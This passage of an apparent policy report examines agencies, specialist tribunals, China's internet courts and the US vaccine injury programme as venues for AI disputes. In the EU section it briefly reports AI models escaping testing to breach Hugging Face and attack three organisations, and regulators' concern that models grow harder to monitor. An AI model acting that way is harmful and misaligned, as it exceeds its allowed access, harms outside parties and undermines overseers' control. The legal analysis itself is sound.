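The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, filled one such gap in less than three weeks. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call, commissioned by the political consultant Steve Kramer, in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, but Congress passed it long before anyone could clone a voice with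 AI. On 8 February the FCC issued a declaratory ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Act's restrictions applied to them immediately, and state attorneys general and people who received such calls could rely on the ruling when they sued.

The FCC could rule quickly because it had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November and had to interpret only one word of an existing statute. The ruling also mattered less to the Biden case than its timing suggests, because the message was a recording and the Act already covered recordings. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, which forbids callers to disguise their number to deceive people. The ruling matters more for AI voices that hold a live conversation.

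The 1991 Act also covers fake voices only on the telephone, not in online videos. Sharma and Rozenshtein count this fragmentation among the main weaknesses of American agencies, since each has authority over only one part of a technology that concerns them all. A court may also now interpret the Act without treating the FCC's interpretation as binding.

The FTC took much longer to build its law on data security, and used a broader statute. The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices and does not mention computer security. From the early 2000s, the agency applied those words to companies that had failed to protect their customers' data. Typically it investigated, drafted a complaint that listed the company's failings, and offered to settle. The company signed a consent order, usually without admitting anything, and agreed to run a security programme and submit to outside audits,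 often for 20 years. The order bound only that company, but the FTC published it along with the complaint, and other companies' lawyers studied them to learn what the agency regarded as careless.

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog defended the FTC's practice of developing privacy law case by case in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). Nearly all the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlement, so judges had said very little about them. Yet the settlements worked much like precedent, because the agency tried to be consistent and lawyers relied on its earlier complaints when they advised clients. As cases accumulated, the law became broader and more detailed. The FTC began by holding companies to their own privacy promises, and later treated certain security failings as unfair even when the company had promised nothing.

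If Solove and Hartzog are right, an agency can partly solve the problem of settlements, because other companies can read what the FTC thinks the settling company did wrong and what that company must now do.

In *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016), Gus Hurwitz rejected the comparison between FTC settlements and the common law. Common-law judges do not choose their cases, and they hear both sides before giving reasons. The FTC chooses its targets and writes the complaint, and a company may settle because fighting would cost more, whatever the merits. An uncontested complaint shows what the agency believes the law is. Hurwitz also doubted that such documents give other companies fair notice of what they must do.

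The dispute between the FTC and LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, supports part of this criticism. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security company found the file in 2008 and later passed it to the FTC. LabMD refused to settle, and in 2013 the FTC brought a case before its own in-house judge. The judge dismissed it in 2015, having found no proof that the lapse had harmed patients or was likely to. The commissioners, who had authorised the case, reversed the judge in 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme.

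In 2018 a federal appeals court set the order aside. The court assumed, without deciding, that the lapse was an unfair practice. But the order required LabMD to meet a standard of reasonableness rather than to stop any particular practice, and the court held that this was too vague to enforce. LabMD had stopped most of its operations more than four years earlier.

Hurwitz had objected that nobody was testing the FTC's orders, and the first appeals court to review the terms of one in a data-security case found a basic defect in the remedy. The defect did not concern the agency's power over data security, which another appeals court had upheld in 2015 in a case against the hotel group Wyndham. The FTC responded by writing more specific orders that name safeguards such as encryption and yearly staff training. The review therefore improved the FTC's orders, but it took place only because one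 small company refused to sign a consent order.

The FTC has since used the same method on AI. In December 2023 it settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The order barred the chain for five years from using such systems for surveillance.

### The European Commission and the escaped agents

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a statute written for AI, whereas the FCC and the FTC had to fit AI into statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which power chatbots and agents, to notify the Commission when they know they are building one. They must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists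 biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI among these risks.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and request access to a model to test it. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps these powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

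These powers largely settle when anyone may block a model, but they come with conditions. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may require a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about harm on a European scale. The Commission needs evidence, as a judge does before granting an injunction, but unlike a judge it can obtain that evidence itself, from the developer's files and from the model.

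The Commission had reason to use its new powers almost at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes these requests, which covered copyright as well as security, as the first use of the new powers.

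On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient. By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

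The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026, so it had not fined either company or restricted any model over the break-ins. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings against both companies could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

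One obstacle is a new question about whether the Act applies. Some lawyers doubt that it does, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc notes that Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that existing legislation can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). If the Commission adopts her reading in a decision against either company, that company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

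So far, the inquiry supports Landis's argument about investigation more than his argument about action. Within about two months of the first disclosures, the Commission had questioned most of the industry, which no plaintiff could have done. But American states were already suing OpenAI in October, partly over rogue agents, while the Commission was still collecting answers. Neither the inquiry nor the lawsuits had produced a ruling on who is responsible when an agent breaks into someone else's system.

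### Capture, politics and inaction

Critics of agencies often start with capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Landis had become less optimistic about agencies by 1960, when he complained in a report for President-elect John F. Kennedy that constant contact with industry representatives made even honest officials see things the industry's way.

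AI regulators are exposed to capture because so much of what they know comes from the companies. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November 2026, The Future Society, other campaign groups and several researchers complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. An agency that cannot check what a company tells it will find capture harder to resist, although this reliance is not itself evidence of capture.

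Scherer replies that money buys influence everywhere. A rich company can lobby an agency, but it can also hire better experts for a trial, or settle the cases it expects to lose. Corporate influence is therefore an argument against agencies only if they are easier to influence than courts, which probably varies. Comments on a proposed regulation are normally public, unlike the terms of most private settlements. But an agency deals with the same few companies for years, which gives them more time to influence it than they have with a jury.

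The objection about political direction is harder to answer. Landis hoped that agencies would keep some distance from politics, while critics in the 1930s called them a "headless fourth branch" of government because they seemed accountable to nobody. Sharma and Rozenshtein have the opposite worry, that a new administration can change an agency's priorities and even its enforcement of existing rules.

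The FTC has already reversed one of its AI orders. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed but false customer reviews, and barred the company from offering a service for generating reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A developer that treated the order as precedent, as Solove and Hartzog would have expected, could rely on it for about a year.

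Supporters can reply that voters are entitled to change policy, and that how much AI risk to accept is a political question whoever decides it. That is a good defence of changing a regulation through public rulemaking, where the agency must explain itself and consider objections, but a weaker defence of changing the law by choosing which cases to bring or drop.

An agency can also do nothing. The agency in the second version of Dolan's case had no duty to take up her complaint, and American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to prosecute. A judge must rule on a properly brought claim unless the parties settle. Limited budgets are one reason agencies fail to act. Landis found in 1960 that the Federal Power Commission, which regulated natural gas prices, would need about 13 years to clear its pending cases.

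The same worry applies to the AI Act. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The open letter's signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

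Legislators can reduce the problem with deadlines and larger budgets, and outsiders can supply some of the missing information. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies, but it does not have to open a case in response to either. For someone in Dolan's position, the more useful protection is the right to sue even when the agency does nothing, which depends on the legislature leaving the courts open.

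## The case for specialist tribunals

If its statute let Ruth Dolan bring a claim, a specialist tribunal could not ignore it, as an agency could. Supporters argue that a tribunal hearing only AI disputes would learn faster and decide sooner than ordinary courts, and that its rulings would be narrower than a regulation.

The argument that tribunal members would learn faster than judges rests largely on how many cases each would hear. If 600 American judges shared 600 AI injury cases a year, each would hear one, learn from the parties' experts how developers test a language model, and then go back to contract disputes and drug cases. Ten tribunal members sharing the same 600 cases would hear 60 each. After a year they would know which tests are routine, and they would be more likely to notice if a developer's expert presented a poor test as standard practice.

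Specialist tribunals should also decide sooner, because nobody would have to explain the basics again in every case and AI claims would not wait behind criminal trials. They could rule narrowly, too. Dolan's panel could rule only on chatbots that answer questions about doses, whereas the drafters of a regulation must settle in advance which chatbots and which questions it covers. A narrow ruling does less damage if it is wrong, but it leaves more questions open, so developers need many such rulings to know their legal position.

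### Three designs for an AI tribunal

Dominguez Braswell (2025) made the case for specialist tribunals in *Law at the speed of innovation*. She is a US magistrate judge in Colorado, a federal judge who handles much of the work before trial. Generalist judges, she wrote, "cannot realistically conduct detailed inquiries into every emerging technology". She thought a tribunal might appeal both to people who find regulation too slow and to people who fear sweeping rules. Her article offers the idea for discussion rather than as a detailed plan, but it sketches three designs that differ a good deal in who could use them.

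| Design | Who starts a case | Whom the answer binds |
|---|---|---|
| Review body tied to an agency | A company that contests the agency's order | The company and the agency; later cases too, if the body's top level has ruled |
| Forum used by consent | Both sides, by agreement | Only those who agreed |
| Body that answers courts' technical questions | A judge | Nobody; the judge decides how much weight to give the answer |

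Her model for the review body is the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which Congress created in 1970. A separate agency inspects workplaces and issues citations for safety violations. An employer who disputes a citation takes it to the commission, whose judges hear evidence and interpret the law but cannot write or enforce regulations. Workers can challenge little more than the time the employer gets to fix a hazard. In an AI version, the developer could contest an order about drug advice, but Dolan could not start a case. The design also needs an agency to issue the orders, and Congress has not created one for AI.

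The commission's recent history also shows that a small specialist body can stop setting binding precedent because the president and Senate have not filled two or three seats. Its judges' decisions become binding only if the commissioners review them, and from April 2023 there were too few commissioners to do that. When Dominguez Braswell wrote her article, there were none.

A forum that both sides agree to use would not need an agency and could start work quickly. It suits two companies arguing over an AI contract, since both may want a fast answer from someone who understands the subject. It suits Dolan less well, because after her injury the developer would agree to the forum only if it expected to do better there than before a jury. The developer could instead write the forum into its terms of use, but then she would have consented before she knew she had anything to dispute.

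Private organisations already sell something similar. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* presents a paper, co-written by the head of the American Arbitration Association, predicting that courts will produce costly and fragmented results in disputes over AI agents. The association would gain business if companies believed this prediction. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, from another provider, JAMS, more frankly takes seriously the objection that private mediation lets companies settle quietly while the rest of the industry learns nothing. It also accepts that only a court, a regulator or an independent investigation can make an authoritative public finding. A consent tribunal could avoid part of this problem by publishing its decisions, though some companies might then refuse to use it.

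The third design leaves ordinary courts in charge. A judge in Dolan's case could ask the tribunal whether the developer could have tested common drug combinations before release, and at what cost. The answer would not bind the judge or settle whether a chatbot is a product, which is a question of law. But other judges could read the published answers, which after some years might give courts a shared account of what competent testing involves.

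None of these designs lets an injured person bring an unwilling developer before a panel of experts. The tribunal in the third version of Dolan's case would allow this, and it would need a different kind of statute, closer to the one that created the American programme for vaccine injuries.

### Agents and personal data

In 2024, the American policy writer Dean Ball proposed a venue for one type of AI dispute in *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an article in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The article starts with agency law, the part of the common law that determines when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf. In Ball's example, someone hired to move furniture stops to buy packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket for themselves, and hits a car on the way. Courts have long experience of deciding whether the employer should pay in such cases.

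Ball would treat an AI agent as a tool whose user is responsible for what it does, unless the agent goes far outside the scope of its "employment". The user agreement, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the user's request would define that scope. If a user asks an agent to book a flight and it picks an expensive one, the user would probably pay. If it does something nobody could have meant by the request, the developer might have to pay. Disputes about scope would go either to a new arbitration system, perhaps run partly by AI, with an appeal to the civil courts, or straight to those courts. Ball left the design of the venue for later work.

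*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from injury claims over their customers' misuse of the models. This would remove some disputes from the courts altogether, whereas the 2024 proposal would have created a new forum for them.

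The 2024 proposal works best between a user and a developer, because they have an agreement that an arbitrator can read. Arbitration depends on such an agreement, and a stranger whose computers an agent attacks has not made one. OpenAI's models were being tested when they breached Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no customer request to define the scope of the job.

Canada came closer to creating a specialist body by statute. Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, combined a new privacy law, an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and a Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. Blakes' *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* explains that the tribunal would have heard appeals from certain decisions of the Privacy Commissioner. It would also have imposed fines that the commissioner recommended. The tribunal would have had no more than six members,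 at least three of them with experience in privacy law.

The bill had a privacy part and an AI part, and the tribunal's powers came only from the privacy part. So legislators did not send AI disputes to the tribunal, even though they were setting it up while writing an AI statute. Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* records that in November 2024 the parties were still divided over whether to remove the tribunal. The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

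### China's internet courts

China opened its first specialist court for online disputes in Hangzhou in 2017, followed by courts in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. They hear certain types of case that arise on the internet, largely through online procedures, and appeals usually go to an ordinary higher court. They have decided several new questions about AI, so although they are not AI tribunals, they are the closest existing test of the idea.

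The Guangzhou court ruled first. The claimant, a Shanghai company that holds the Chinese licence to the Japanese superhero Ultraman, found that a website would draw recognisable Ultraman figures on request. The website's operator had not built the image model and was paying another company for access to it. The court gave its judgment on 8 February 2024. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) reports that this was one month and three days after the case was filed.

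The court held that the operator had infringed the claimant's rights to copy and adapt the character. It ordered the operator to block infringing images, for example with keyword filters, and to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), a thirtieth of what the claimant wanted. The court refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model. According to Linklaters' *China* (2024), the operator had failed to do three things required by China's 2023 regulations on generative AI: set up a complaints system for rights holders, warn users to respect copyright, and label its images as AI-generated. The court could rule so quickly partly because a regulator had already written those duties.

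In Hangzhou, the same company sued a platform whose users trained small add-ons to an image model on pictures of Ultraman they uploaded. Other users could then use these to produce more pictures of the character. According to the law firm CMS, the company filed on 20 February 2024 and the court gave judgment seven months later, on 25 September. The platform appealed on 28 October, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision on 30 December. The platform had to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan.

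The Guangzhou and Hangzhou courts reasoned differently. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Guangzhou decision as close to strict liability, since the court considered the operator's fault only when it set the damages, not when it found infringement. The Hangzhou court held that the users had decided what to generate, so the platform was liable only if it had carelessly helped them. The court considered how famous the character was, how the platform made money and whether the platform had taken reasonable precautions. The facts explain part of the difference, because the Guangzhou operator's own service generated the pictures. But a Chinese developer could not tell from the two rulings which approach the next court would take, and neither ruling is binding precedent.

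According to Bird & Bird, internet courts usually reach judgment in a few months, while ordinary Chinese civil litigation takes six months to two years. Guangzhou's 34 days were exceptionally short. The Hangzhou case took longer than a few months at first instance, which would have been normal in an ordinary court.

### The imaginary campus

The Hangzhou Internet Court's best-known AI case began on 29 June 2025, when a Mr Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college in Yunnan province and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus was real, offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and later suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the error only after he gave it the college's admissions information. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan on 25 July, according to a Xinhua report in 浙江法治报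 (2026).

Published accounts disagree about when he lost. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates the decision to January 2026, while CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates it to December 2025. December is right, because the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had already taken effect. Litigants in China normally have 15 days to appeal, and neither side did, so the parties must have received the judgment by the middle of the month. The January date may come from the press, which covered the case widely in January. With a December judgment, the whole case took less than five months.

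*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in Hangzhou's province of Zhejiang, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. The court first considered the promise to pay. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to announce any such offer, and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot produced. The court also found that ordinary people would not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer of compensation.

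Next came the question that American judges are still arguing about. The court held that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so the developer was liable only if it was at fault. It gave four reasons:

- A general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable standard for quality inspection.
- The information it generates is not normally highly dangerous.
- The developer cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates.
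- Strict liability might burden developers too heavily and hold back the AI industry.

An expert body might be well placed to judge the first three reasons, which concern the technology. The fourth is a view about economic policy, and a judge who knows how a chatbot works has no special authority on that subject.

To decide whether the developer was at fault, the court set out three duties. A developer must strictly screen out illegal content. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them more directly when something important is at stake. It must also use the technical measures that are normal in the industry to make answers more reliable. It does not have to guarantee that every answer is true. This developer had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and beside the conversation, and its chatbot looked up documents before answering. The court found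 no fault, and no proof that the user had lost anything or that the error had affected his choice of college.

Dolan would have a better case under the same test because she was injured and had asked about medicines. CTILS notes that the court expected prominent warnings when a professional question concerns someone's safety, so a label at the bottom of the screen might not be enough. It also notes that the court expected higher technical standards from services that extend to healthcare.

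Xiao Wan, the presiding judge of the court's cross-border trade division, defended the fault standard in 浙江法治报 as a way to let the rules develop. Courts would form a shared view of reasonable care by judging one developer's conduct after another. This is the learning argument for a specialist court, and defenders of the common law say roughly the same about ordinary judges. The argument holds only if other people can read the decisions. The court published a summary as a "typical case", a Chinese practice that guides other judges without binding them, but CTILS found that the full judgment was still not public in February 2026.

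### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held a company liable for a false statement by its chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

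Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims of up to C$5,000 online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

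The Hangzhou and British Columbia decisions both depended on fault, and their results differed because the facts did. Rivers applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, under which a business must take reasonable care not to mislead a customer who relies on it, so he did not need to decide whether the chatbot was a product. Air Canada's chatbot was answering on the airline's behalf about the airline's own fares, which the airline knew better than anyone. Moffatt had good reason to believe the answer, spent money because of it, and could prove how much. The user in Hangzhou had asked a general chatbot about a college its developer did not run, and could prove no loss. The developer could also describe its precautions, whereas Air Canada did little to explain why its chatbot had been wrong.

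The Hangzhou court might well have decided *Moffatt* the same way as the tribunal did. 环球网, a Chinese news site, reports the judge's caution that a company may be bound by what its AI says where users can reasonably rely on it, and gives AI customer service as the example.

*Moffatt* is weak evidence for an AI tribunal, because the Civil Resolution Tribunal knows no more about AI than most courts do. It better supports the case for cheap procedure, since few people would hire a lawyer to recover C$650, and without the tribunal there would probably have been no ruling. The ruling binds only the parties, although lawyers in many countries have discussed it. Ordinary courts can also reach such a result. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* describes a finding by the Regional Court of Munich that Google can be liable for AI search summaries that falsely accused two publishers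 of fraud.

### What is an AI dispute?

Disputes about AI are harder to define as a category than disputes about tax, because AI is used in medicine, hiring, banking and cars. Dominguez Braswell thinks AI may be too broad for a body modelled on the workplace safety commission, and accepts that many disputes involving AI need no special knowledge of it.

A Chinese car case shows how hard it would be to define an AI tribunal's jurisdiction. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a buyer who chose an electric car partly for its automatic emergency braking, which worked far less well than the seller had claimed. The manual warned that the system only assisted the driver. A district court in Huaihua, an ordinary court, nevertheless found that the system fell short of the safety a consumer could reasonably expect and was unreasonably dangerous. An AI tribunal that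 took this case would be deciding questions of car safety, but anyone who wanted to exclude the case would have to explain why software that recognises obstacles is not AI.

The outcome may depend on this boundary. In Huaihua, the law of defective products applied, and a disclaimer did not protect the seller from liability. In Hangzhou, the chatbot was treated as a service, and its warnings helped the developer win. When two venues apply different tests, a well-advised company will first argue about which should hear the case, and that argument can take up the time a specialist body was meant to save.

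China defines its internet courts' work by types of online dispute, which is easier than defining AI, but similar questions still end up elsewhere. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that a district court in Shanghai cleared an AI platform of copyright infringement in November 2025 because it had a complaints system and suitable terms of use. Another Shanghai court decided whether the prompts that people type into image generators can have copyright. (It held that a simple list of keywords cannot.)

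Two of Dominguez Braswell's designs largely avoid the problem because the parties or a judge would decide when a case needs the tribunal. A legislature that wanted a compulsory tribunal could define its jurisdiction by a question, such as whether the developer of an advanced model tested it adequately before release. Such cases would involve few companies and require real expertise. This definition would probably exclude Dolan's case, which depends as much on pharmacology as on AI.

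### Too few cases, and the same parties

A narrow definition also makes it more likely that a tribunal will get too few cases to learn from. China's internet courts get many cases because they cover the internet as a whole. *2023年广州互联网法院版权典型案例及评析* (Guangzhou Internet Court research group, 2024) reports 10,171 new copyright cases in Guangzhou in 2023, and *2023年杭州互联网法院版权典型案例及评析* (张, 卢 and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,311 in Hangzhou. But 92 per cent of the Guangzhou cases were about putting other people's work online, an old problem by internet standards, so the judges learn mostly about the internet rather than AI.

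Parties can still settle in a specialist court. Of the 10,492 copyright cases that the Guangzhou court closed in 2023, 74 per cent ended in mediation or withdrawal, leaving about 2,700. If an American AI tribunal received 200 claims a year and the same share settled, it would decide 52. That is about one decision a month on each of medical advice, self-harm, privacy and rogue agents. This might still be more than any single judge would see, but too few to justify a large permanent staff. The tribunal could share members with other bodies until its caseload grew, or take referred questions from courts across the country.

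Developers would still have an advantage in a tribunal over families who sue only once. Marc Galanter pointed out in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that repeat litigants also get to know the decision-makers. This is more likely in a specialist tribunal than in an ordinary court, because a few companies and their lawyers would argue most of the cases and might also be the most likely source of new tribunal members. Critics have long accused the US patent appeals court of favouring patent holders.

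A repeat litigant can also be someone other than the developer. The same licensing company brought both Ultraman cases, and in Guangzhou it won a broad ruling against a small website that had not built the model. Legislators can limit repeat litigants' influence by giving tribunal members long fixed terms, assigning cases at random and paying for lawyers to represent injured people. A forum that needs the parties' consent is more exposed to this influence, because a company that dislikes its decisions can stop agreeing to use it.

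### The politics of the Chinese courts

Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and in 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western ideal. Promoting AI is national policy, and the Hangzhou court cited the growth of the industry as a reason for its ruling. The Guangzhou court also warned in its judgment against placing excessive obligations on AI services. Official media approved, and *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026), a selection of Chinese press comment for the state magazine *Beijing Review*, includes a *Workers' Daily* article arguing that frequent penalties for false answers could stifle innovation.

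This limits what other countries can learn from the results. A more independent tribunal might weigh the industry's interests differently, and injured people might not trust a less independent one. Online filing and short timetables are easier to borrow because they do not depend on who appoints the judges. American judges also consider how liability affects innovation, though they have less reason to follow a government's industrial plan. The Hangzhou court does not always side with local companies. The platform that lost the second Ultraman case is based in the city, although it had to pay only 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the claimant had asked for.

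## Vaccine injuries as a test of the specialist tribunal

China's internet courts have heard only a few AI disputes so far, but an American tribunal for vaccine injuries has a much longer record. It had dealt with 26,670 claims by August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health department agency that helps run the programme. An injured person can also start a claim there without anyone else's consent.

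### The whooping-cough lawsuits

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many American parents feared that the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) could cause brain damage. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) attributes part of the alarm to sensational television programmes. Parents sued. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), DTP manufacturers faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

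Later research largely failed to confirm the fear, and geneticists traced some of the supposed injuries to a genetic form of epilepsy. But the lawsuits threatened the supply of vaccines whether or not their claims were true. In 1986 Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which shields manufacturers and the people who give vaccines from most lawsuits. In exchange, the act created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which opened in 1988.

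The programme is a no-fault scheme. A claimant has to show that a vaccine caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless or that the vaccine was defective. Under a similar scheme for chatbots, nobody would need to decide whether a chatbot is a product before paying Ruth Dolan.

### How a claim works

Suppose a woman has a flu vaccination and her shoulder becomes stiff and painful the next day. If the injury lasts more than six months, she can file a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims within three years of the first symptom. The petition is against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. The health department's medical staff review her records, and Justice Department lawyers then tell the court whether the government accepts her claim.

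Her case goes to a special master, a judicial officer who hears only vaccine claims. The court's judges appoint special masters for four-year terms, and the statute allows at most eight (Congressional Research Service, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*, 2026).

The Vaccine Injury Table determines what she must prove. It lists the injuries that the law presumes each vaccine caused if the first symptom appears within a set time. A shoulder injury within 48 hours of a flu vaccination is on the table, so she only has to show that hers fits the description. The government can still defeat the claim by proving that something else caused the injury.

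If her condition were not on the table, she would have to prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. Under the test from the case *Althen*, she would need a medical theory linking the vaccine to her condition, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. She would usually have to hire experts, as in an ordinary lawsuit.

The programme pays successful claimants for medical costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. A family that wins a claim over a death receives $250,000. The programme also pays the claimant's lawyer, even in a losing case, if the claim was made in good faith and had a reasonable basis. The money comes from a fund financed by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25. KFF reports that the fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025.

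Either side can ask a judge of the Court of Federal Claims to review the special master's decision, and can then appeal to the Federal Circuit. Both courts review the decision much as an appeals court reviews an ordinary trial judgment.

The woman can also reject the result and sue the manufacturer in an ordinary court, but she would give up any award. The Act bars claims over side effects that nobody could have avoided, and in *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court held that this rules out every claim of defective vaccine design. That leaves mainly claims about manufacturing faults and poor warnings. Generalist judges finally settled this point 25 years after the Act passed.

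A claimant may also go to the ordinary courts if the special master has not decided the case within 240 days. Few people used to do this, but hundreds have sued Merck since 2022 over its Gardasil vaccine, and one lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). For such claimants, the tribunal is little more than a required step before suing.

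### Years instead of months

Congress first gave the special masters a year to decide each claim and cut this to 240 days in 1989. Decisions have taken much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed these times in *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (1999) and *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2014).

| Source | Claims | Time taken |
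|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1999 | Claims in the programme's first decade | About 14 per cent within a year |
| GAO, 2014 | Filed since October 1998 and decided by March 2014 | 5.5 years on average |
| GAO, 2014 | Filed since October 2008 and decided by March 2014 | 587 days on average |
| HRSA, 2026 | All claims | 2 to 3 years on average |

The 5.5-year average is high because it includes thousands of autism claims that spent years on hold. The 587-day average is too low because it leaves out the 40 per cent of claims in that group that were still pending, which tend to be the slower ones. HRSA's figure of two to three years is probably the best guide to how long an ordinary claim takes.

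*Vaccine Claims System Slow to Compensate Injured* (2014), a news investigation in Insurance Journal, found that fewer than 7 per cent of 7,876 non-autism claims finished within 240 days. GAO notes that the 240-day legal limit excludes time when a case is suspended, although claimants are still waiting for money during that time. The court did not track suspensions, so nobody could tell how many claims had exceeded the limit.

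Much of the delay comes before a special master can apply any expertise. Claimants often file without complete medical records, and for claims filed in the 2010 fiscal year the department's medical review took more than 700 days on average. A panel of AI experts would face the same delay if it had to wait for chat logs and hospital files.

Congress has also never raised the limit of eight special masters, although claims rose by 62 per cent between the 2015 and 2025 fiscal years. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Statistical Report for the Fiscal Year October 1, 2024* (2025) lists 1,301 new petitions that year, 1,331 closed and 3,402 pending at the end, or about 425 for each special master. Even with no new claims, clearing the backlog at that year's pace would take two and a half years. The caseload barely changed in the next ten months, when HRSA counted 966 new claims and 978 decisions.

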